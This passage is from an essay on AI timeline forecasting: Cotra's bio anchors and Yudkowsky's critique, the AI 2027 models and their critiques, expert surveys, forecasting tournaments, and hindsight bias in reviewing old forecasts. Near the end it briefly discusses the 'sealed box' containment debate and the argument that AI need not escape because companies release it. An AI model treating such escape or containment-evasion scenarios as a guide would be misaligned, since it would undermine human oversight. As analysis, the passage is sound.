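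Cotra accounted for growing knowledge by assuming that algorithms become 30% more efficient each year. Yudkowsky replied that if so, researchers should be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times the computing power. In 2006 nobody knew how to train networks with many layers, however much computing power they had. The leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to get better results from one bigger model. A steady rate of improvement doesn't account for new knowledge that makes possible what no amount of computing power could achieve before.

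Yudkowsky also noticed that 2050 was 30 years after 2020. The writer Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. This match is weaker evidence, because the most common answer in Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions was closer to 20 years.

Cotra's defenders replied that she hadn't assumed developers would build AGI by training one giant model. Her dates were for when that route would become affordable. If it works at all, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by then, so

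P(transformative AI by *t*) ≥ P(the giant model is affordable by *t*).

Epoch AI calls this a "soft upper bound" on the date. Cotra herself thought the model gave too high a probability for the next few years, when regulation or other bottlenecks could slow progress, and too low a probability for later decades, when researchers would have found other approaches.

Yudkowsky answered that the route might not work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. OpenAI's loss figures kept falling well after GPT-4, which is evidence against this, although the later models may differ from the design he had in mind.

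Yudkowsky also conceded a point to the imaginary Open Philanthropy in his own dialogue. He had called the estimate uninformative and also said its date was too late, which is hard to defend as a single criticism. He then separated the two claims, saying that the brain comparison was useless and that his own model of AI happened to give earlier dates. He gave few dates, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

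### Which number was wrong

By 2026 forecasts centred on the 2050s looked too late, and Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 back in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander went back to find out what had gone wrong. He used a 2025 comparison by John Crox of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with what Epoch had since measured:

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
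|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Computing power in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and prices, but they left out that companies would make each training run longer, and they were badly wrong about algorithms.

A gap of 12 orders of magnitude, the size Alexander mentions, would close in 22 years at the expected rate and in 12 years at the measured rate. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic efficiency reduces the time from 22 years to 13, so that figure accounts for most of the error.

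Cotra had based her number mainly on a paper about image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold because she thought progress would be faster on narrow tasks with clear scores than toward a transformative model. The original figure was already far too low, and the adjustment made her estimate worse. Later research found that the rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Progress is slower on tasks that have become easy, as matching a 2012 image program had by 2019, because researchers have already found most of the improvements.

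Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on any other part. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this soon afterwards, but only as an aside to a different criticism. Cotra thought the horizon length was the largest uncertainty, and critics attacked the strangest anchors, such as the one that treats every ancestral animal as a nematode worm. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result.

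Yudkowsky was right that knowledge of algorithms was the weak point. But one bad number didn't make the whole calculation useless, since Crox got 2030 when he put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model. And by the time Alexander wrote, nothing as disruptive as the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had occurred. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky still had a good argument for early dates, which was that either current methods would work soon or people would find better ones before 2050.

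The 2030 date is still unconfirmed, however. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by February 2026, so Alexander compared the date with what people believed then. Crox also used growth rates that nobody could have looked up in 2020, though a forecaster at the time could at least have given the algorithmic rate a wide range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra for using single values for such numbers, which made her too confident. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

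### The first AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project published a date model with *AI 2027* in April 2025. One version of it replaced the brain with METR's time horizon. Its target was a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model worked like this:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months.
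2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.
3. Give about 40% to a constant doubling time and 40% to one that shrinks by 10% with every doubling.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap, then shorten the wait because AI speeds up research.
5. Repeat many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers, and report the spread of dates.

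In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code. The main target was the shrinking doubling time. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less, *n* doublings take

*T*₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds *T*₀/α, which is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite. Before the adjustments in step 4, the two forecasters' choices lead to these waits:

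| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but it adds only eight months to the forecast if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. A Reddit user ran the whole simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

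An infinite horizon can make sense, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have one. But α and *T*₀ alone determine when the horizon becomes infinite. The team gave no uncertainty for α, and if it were 5% instead of 10%, the 45 months would become 90. The critique also found that one of the team's arguments for acceleration counted against it. The team had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this makes progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it really is. Lifland, who checked the article for factual errors, agreed to remove the argument.

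Others defended the team without disputing most of the mathematics. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* objects that the critic demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts many of the critic's technical points but argues that a flawed model can still be useful. Its author had already set the chance of the shrinking curve to about zero when trying the code.

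Publishing the code made it possible to find the flaws. The model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he didn't know about. AI Futures Project reports that he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right.

### The rebuilt model

The team's December 2025 model predicts when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The model tracks effective compute, which grows faster as AI helps with research. At first, the team used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute the automated coder needs. This was unsatisfactory because nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

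In August 2026 the team added two other ways to estimate it. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In its simplest form, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift for an automated coder at 20. The wait is

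5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to about May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in a survey. Starting the forecast from 1.2 moves the date to the spring of 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027.

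The doubling time is no more certain. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, doubling about every two months. But the first figure was a median from 30 heavy users of Claude Code, while the second was a geometric mean.

The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. It is only a weak reason, because the same three people chose the numbers for all the methods. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the three may have been biased toward confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift numbers.

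### New evidence or a new model

A forecaster's median can move because of new evidence or because of a change to the model. The successors to Cotra's report illustrate the difference. In 2023, Davidson changed Cotra's model by adding recursive self-improvement, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then kept Davidson's model but replaced its growth rates with measured ones, and this new evidence moved the date to 2030.

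The AI Futures medians are harder to separate. Lifland told AXRP that the timing of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April change:

| Reason | What kind of change |
|---|---|
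| Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend | New evidence |
| METR's revised measurements showed faster growth | A better measurement, partly of old models |
| The team looked again at the doubling time in existing data | New analysis of old evidence |
| Kokotajlo cut the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one | A judgement, after seeing Opus 4.6 |

The first three led Kokotajlo to shorten his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. A simple extrapolation gives an idea of how much each change mattered. If the 80% horizon was one hour, three years of work was 69 months away at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Cutting the requirement to one year brings the wait down to 44 months. About three quarters of the shift therefore comes from the faster trend and a quarter from Kokotajlo's judgement about how long a horizon is enough. (His actual median moved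 by less, because the full model includes other effects.)

In August the medians moved slightly earlier again, but the meaning of the forecasts had also changed. The team now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had assumed none. The team also corrected an approximation that had made progress too fast in the model, and added the time companies need to train new models before they can benefit from better software. The April and August medians alone don't show these changes. The model is online, so Anna can change one number at a time and see how the date changes.

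The team moved its forecast toward 2027 in November after METR's report on Anthropic, so the change was mostly due to new evidence. If METR is right, the August models underestimated the pace of progress and were overconfident, since they gave almost no probability to such a large speed-up.

The forecasters allow for errors in their model, but by different amounts. In August, Kokotajlo accepted the model's date for the automated coder almost unchanged. Lifland chose a later date because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 was too confident, and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

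## Asking experts and trained forecasters

Three people chose the numbers for the AI Futures models, so any assumption they share affects every version. Anna could instead ask hundreds of AI researchers for a date and combine their answers, or ask people with a good record of forecasting other events. Researchers have tried both, and the dates for enough of the smaller predictions have passed that their accuracy can be checked.

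### What AI researchers expect

Grace leads the longest-running series of surveys. Her team at AI Impacts emails researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks some when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when there will be "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them that way.

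| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Each date is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three rounds. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that round's main figures.

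The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, also gave 2060. In the next round of the original survey, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date was 13 years earlier. From 2016 to 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

Few people answer these surveys. For the latest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies and removed the people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate skews the results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare in 2023 had replied at similar rates. The invitation list may be a bigger problem. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those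 companies now publish less at the conferences it uses to find participants. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out. In December 2024, the best model in METR's series had a time horizon of 40 minutes.

### How the wording moves the date

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. For any year *t*, therefore,

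P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*).

The researchers instead expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation. In 2023 their dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the gap has been at least 56 years in every round. Individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, since Grace's team usually gives different versions of a question to different random groups. But both groups came from the same population and should have given similar dates.

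Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations also had to first estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

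That preparation resembles the experiments in which people listed the parts of a task and then gave longer estimates. It may have made the researchers think about the years when AI can drive trucks but can't perform surgery, whereas those asked about "every task" may have pictured only the endpoint, as Yudkowsky had. This explanation is a guess, and the surveys can't confirm it because the two sets of questions differed in several ways.

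Grace's team also varies how people state their uncertainty. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half the participants gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view would read points off the same curve F(t) in both cases. If she thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" to one version and "50%" to the other.

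In 2023, people asked for a year put a 50% chance of human-level AI at 2040, 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. People asked for a percentage may stay low because a high one feels like a bold claim. The years in the question may also influence which answers seem reasonable.

The forecast also depends on how the answers are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) divides the analysis into two steps, fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then combining the curves. AI Impacts combines them by averaging the probabilities for each year. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also gives the median answers for full automation of labor, which were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years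 for 90%. These numbers are so round that they don't look calculated. The median answer puts the 50% chance in 2116, but averaging the curves gave 2136. Some of that difference probably comes from the question's wording, since the medians seem to cover only people who were asked for years rather than probabilities.

Grace's team also asked researchers how far their area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level 19 years after 2023. That is much closer to the 24 years the researchers predicted for every task than to the 93 years they predicted for every occupation.

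### How well researchers predicted smaller milestones

Nobody can grade the forecast dates for human-level AI yet, but the surveys also cover narrower abilities, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, and at first they looked remarkably accurate. AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast, and six others were late or overdue. The researchers had predicted that AI would write good high-school history essays in 2023, the year Alexander thought it did.

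Alexander then graded the 2022 survey, in which mostly different researchers had answered the same questions. By the time he wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached that soon. Some had been reached even before the survey. For example, the program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers thought AI would need until 2027 to play that well. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had placed between four and ten years away.

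How accurate the 2016 researchers look also depends on how they were asked. One group was asked when AI would have a 50% chance of sorting images into classes and said 2020, while another was asked how likely this was by 2026 and said 50%. Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, one year after the first group's 50% date and five years before the second's. He had used the first group's answers, which made the researchers look well calibrated.

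Alexander suspects that many of the experts chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy or a hard problem, and the answers he lists support this. In 2016, the median date for 15 of the 32 milestones was 2026, exactly ten years away. In 2022, it was 2027 for 16 of them, exactly five years away. If people always say "about seven years" and the event happens seven years after the first survey, the first group will look very accurate, while everyone asked later will have predicted too late a date.

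### Contests and tournaments

Most AI researchers have never practised forecasting. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the term "superforecasters" for people whose forecasts have been unusually accurate, and several organisations have asked superforecasters about AI.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in August 2021 in which experienced forecasters could win money for predicting AI scores on four tests. The hardest was MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students, on which the best AI at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. Less than a year after the contest began, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected for mid-2025.

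Google published that result on the day the question closed, and a one-day delay would have greatly changed the forecast's score. Results on the other tests were more mixed. AI beat the forecast by about ten percentage points on an exam covering 57 subjects, and by only two on recognising actions in videos. It did worse than forecast at classifying pictures altered to fool it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, disease and related subjects. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed about the biggest risks almost as much as before.

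In 2025 the Institute published a report on the accuracy of the short-term forecasts. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One of these outcomes was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had also bet on. It happened in July 2025, though superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and experts 8.6%.

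The participants expected more progress on some climate technologies than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The report did not settle which group to trust about the distant future, because people's accuracy on short-term questions showed no clear relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Alexander cites a milder result from a larger set of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions, but by only 0.88 points on the AI questions. The AI questions may just have been harder.

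### The 2026 expert panel

The Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds or different people have replied. This is difficult to tell in the AI Impacts surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with members of the public.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey round that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Nearly all the progress forecast for more than eight months had appeared within 18 days,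 partly because METR had tested the model before the survey began and the result already existed.

The experts' median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, but now expected faster progress.

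The panel's AGI dates are much later. The Institute uses a demanding definition, AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' forecast is therefore roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their unconditional median is later.

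Asking what panellists will say is different from asking what will happen. The average expert on the LEAP panel expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The Institute first presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario. But an expert who is certain that exactly 23% of panellists will call progress rapid gives no chance to a majority doing so. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, changed its description of the result after criticism, some of it apparently from titotal, who had examined the code of the *AI 2027* model.

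Here are some of the forecasts from these projects beside their outcomes:

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Beating the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | A good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | A good high-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Winning at top-level poker | 2027 | 2019 |
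| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Best score on a 57-subject exam by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Best score on altered pictures by June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | July 2025 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | July 2025 |
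| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

### Too slow about tests, too early about AGI

Most of the misses in the table are forecasts that were too slow. Yet several people who named a date for human-level AI named one that was too early, including Good and Moravec, as well as Yudkowsky in 2001. Both errors are possible at once because human-level AI arrives only when the last of its required abilities does. If the abilities arrive in years *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, then

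*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ).

Suppose that human-level AI takes three abilities, and a forecaster expects them in the wrong order. All the dates here are invented:

| Ability | Forecast | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Proving new theorems | 2045 | 2026 |
| Completing large software projects | 2035 | 2029 |
| Learning a job over several months | 2030 | 2055 |
| All three | 2045 | 2055 |

Her predicted dates are 19 years too late for theorems and six years too late for software, so anyone who grades her in 2030 will conclude that she underestimates AI. But her date for all the abilities together is ten years too early, because the one she considered easiest comes last.

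There is good evidence that forecasters get the order of milestones wrong. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon researchers in 2022 expected AI to reach a milestone and whether AI had reached it. In 2016 researchers thought AI would fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but would not prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066. Alexander judged that nobody had built such a laundry robot by 2023. AI has since helped to prove new theorems, and even if none is quite good enough for a top journal, few people would now expect that milestone to take until 2066.

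The choice of questions probably makes forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. Contest questions have to be scorable, so they tend to be about tests such as MATH, which cover the abilities most likely to improve quickly. Few are about whether an AI can do the job of an accountant who is on leave.

However, the idea that a wrong order also explains the early AGI dates is conjecture. Good and Yudkowsky weren't the people who underestimated MATH scores, and both expected machines to improve themselves very quickly, which is a different mistake. Nobody knows which ability will come last or whether it will be late. If an AI that learns on the job appears in 2028, the researchers who said 2060 will have predicted both the test results and the full set of abilities too late. A proper test of the explanation would need forecasts of each ability and of the full set from the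 same people, and it couldn't be completed until human-level AI exists.

### What averaging can correct

If one researcher guesses too early because she is excited and another too late because he is tired of hype, their errors partly cancel. If everyone makes the same mistake, asking more people doesn't help. Suppose that each forecaster's date is typically off by *s* years and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is then

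*s* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With an invented *s* of 20 years:

| Forecasters | Error if ρ = 0 | Error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| 1,580 | 0.5 | 11.0 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the average of 1,580 researchers is about as accurate as the average of three or four independent ones. A large survey can still report a narrow margin of error, because that margin measures only how precisely the survey captured researchers' opinions. Grace and colleagues warn that their margin was narrower in 2023 than the year before because more people replied, not because respondents agreed more.

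Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share, and AI researchers have many reasons to share them. They attend the same conferences, and they all saw ChatGPT. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI fell by about 20 years after GPT-3, rose by about 15, and fell again in spring 2022. Some of the site's forecasters admitted that the papers that preceded the last drop mostly confirmed what they already believed. In the first three AI Impacts surveys, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Surveying more people from only one of these groups would not have removed that group's shared leaning. Averaging also can't remove the effect of a question's wording, since every respondent reads the same words.

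Alexander warns against the kind of correction Anna would make if she moved the researchers' 2042 earlier because so many forecasts about tests were too slow. People who expect AI soon notice that experts were too cautious, people who expect it late notice that experts fall for hype, and each group corrects in the direction it already favoured. Anna's median of 2036 doesn't conflict with 2042, because her threshold covers 20 office occupations and the survey's covers every task, including surgery. If she wants a second opinion on her median, she should give her exact test to people from different fields before they talk to each other, and ask half of them for years and half for probabilities. She should also ask them all which of the 20 occupations will be last, and why.

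## Judging and revising old forecasts without hindsight bias

By the time Anna finds out how good her panel's answers were, everyone will know what happened. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias could also have affected Yudkowsky's review of his own forecasts, since he called the stage of partly capable AI predictable only after he had seen it.

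### What the experiments found

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an experiment about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. His participants knew little about it. They all read the same description of the two sides. Fischhoff then told four groups how the war ended, giving each group a different ending, and didn't tell a fifth group. Everyone estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

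| Ending | Average estimate from people told no ending | Average estimate from people told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People who thought a given ending had happened rated it 15 to 23 percentage points more likely than others did, although at least three of the four endings were false. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but this hardly reduced the bias.

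Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied how people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

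Hindsight bias is moderate. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues covered 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. That puts the average person who knows the outcome at about the 65th percentile of those who don't. In 2021 Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with 890 people and found a larger effect, about 0.6.

In a 2012 review, Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs divided hindsight bias into three parts. People misremember what they predicted, come to think the outcome was inevitable, and come to think they could have foreseen it. A written forecast prevents only the misremembering. Someone who wrote "20%" in her diary can still believe that the event was bound to happen and that she should have written "80%".

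Warning people about hindsight bias does little. In an experiment on garbled speech, people who knew the words overestimated how many listeners would understand them, even after the researchers told them about this error. Explaining how things could have gone differently helps more. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that the bias shrank when people considered how they would have explained the opposite result. But Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that asking people for ten thoughts about other outcomes made the bias worse. People struggled to think of ten and seem to have concluded that the real outcome was hard to avoid. A forecaster reviewing an old prediction should probably stop after two or three good alternatives.

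### Was the partial stage foreseeable?

In April 2023 Yudkowsky said that his neglect of the partial stage was, to some extent, a predictable sort of mistake. Three questions help to separate a mistake like this from an outcome that only looks obvious now:

1. What did the forecaster write at the time?
2. Did anyone else foresee the outcome then?
3. Would the proposed lesson have misled people in other cases?

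The record from 2021 supports Yudkowsky's memory fairly well. In one discussion that year he said AI might reach interesting levels without improving itself, which made it more plausible to him that AI would stay at those levels for a while. *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a summary of his debates from that period, says he would still have been surprised by a long stage in which people could study AI before it became dangerous. Both fit his 2023 statement that he had come to expect such a stage "a bit more".

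But he had already pictured the stage by September 2021, when he told Christiano and Cotra that he could imagine an odd interval, perhaps three months or two years long, "with strange half-genius systems running around". That describes AI since GPT-4 well, but the interval has already lasted more than three years, so his error by then was mostly about its length.

Hanson in 2008 and Christiano in 2018 did better at predicting the length of the partial stage, since both expected gradual progress. Neither described language models, and the four-year doubling of the economy that Christiano predicted hasn't happened yet. So someone in 2018 could have known a good argument for a long partial stage without knowing what AI would be able to do during it.

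The lesson "expect a long partial stage" would have worked for chess but not for Go. When AlphaGo beat the European champion, the lesson would have suggested that the program might stay at professional level for years, but it beat Lee Sedol only five months later. A better lesson is to give a long partial stage a substantial probability, which would have helped with chess without ruling out AlphaGo's fast progress.

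Yudkowsky's own argument supports only this weaker lesson. He reasoned that AI has to gain its abilities in some order, but that would be true even if it gained them all in one afternoon. His reasoning shows that there will be a stage when AI has only some of these abilities, but not that this stage will be long.

Yudkowsky could also try Slovic and Fischhoff's remedy. If AI had gone from GPT-4 to superintelligence in six weeks, someone could have written an equally convincing review saying that everyone should have known from human evolution that a small improvement can make an enormous difference. Because that review is so easy to write, the long stage can't have been as obvious in advance as it looks now, and his qualifier "to some extent" seems about right.

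### Two other reviews of missed developments

In 2024 Lukas Gloor, who writes about AI risk, reviewed several developments he had failed to predict. During the Covid pandemic he had expected lockdowns to cause larger differences between countries than they did, because he hadn't considered that people would choose to stay at home once hospitals filled up. He also hadn't foreseen that a chatbot would make the public worry about AI, or that companies would connect early general AI to the internet, which made much of the old debate about keeping AI in a sealed box irrelevant.

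Gloor thought he had made the same mistake each time. He had forecast a number, such as infections or AI ability, without asking how people would react when it rose. His forecasts implied a world in which hospitals were overflowing but restaurants were still full. He suggested checking every forecast for contradictions like this, and admitted that his diagnosis might itself be hindsight bias.

People could probably have foreseen that AI wouldn't be kept in a sealed box. Kaj Sotala, who had worked with Armstrong on the collection of AI predictions, replied that he and Roman Yampolskiy had written in 2015 that companies would have strong financial reasons to release ever more capable AI. They also argued that developers would turn systems built only to answer questions into ones that act on their own. Sotala later drew a diagram in which AI doesn't need to escape because somebody releases it,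 though another reader complained that he had hidden it in chapter 22 of a book.

Gloor was more lenient with himself about the public reaction to ChatGPT. He thought nobody could have been expected to predict it before GPT-2 came out in 2019, but that people could have seen it as a possibility at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Specifying the period is useful because a development that nobody could have foreseen in 2012 may have been fairly easy to foresee in 2020.

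In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a different conclusion about his own mistake. He told Yudkowsky in a 2009 podcast that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. He regrets this, but even in hindsight he knows of no principle he could have used to predict what was coming, since nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear in a network of a given size.

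Aaronson had said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know whether the wait would be ten years, a hundred or a thousand. He now thinks he demanded evidence from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who assumed things would stay the same. Some arithmetic supports him. If in 2009 he had spread his probability evenly over the four factors of ten between one year and 10,000 years, he would have given superhuman AI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within a hundred. Someone who takes that uncertainty seriously should prepare for AI to arrive soon.

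Aaronson asked his readers whether in 2010 they had foreseen the boom in generative AI. Several experts replied that they hadn't. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory of the time had suggested no method in sight could achieve such progress. Ernie Davis, a computer scientist, hadn't foreseen it even in 2019. People who comment on a post about being wrong aren't a random sample, but their answers suggest that the success of language models was much harder to foresee than a long partial stage.

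Aaronson also recalls thinking in 2014 that someone should be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed that experts had a good reason for not trying. If he had published the idea with a probability and a date, it would now count as one of the best AI forecasts of the decade. Because he described it in 2023, readers have to rely on his memory.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

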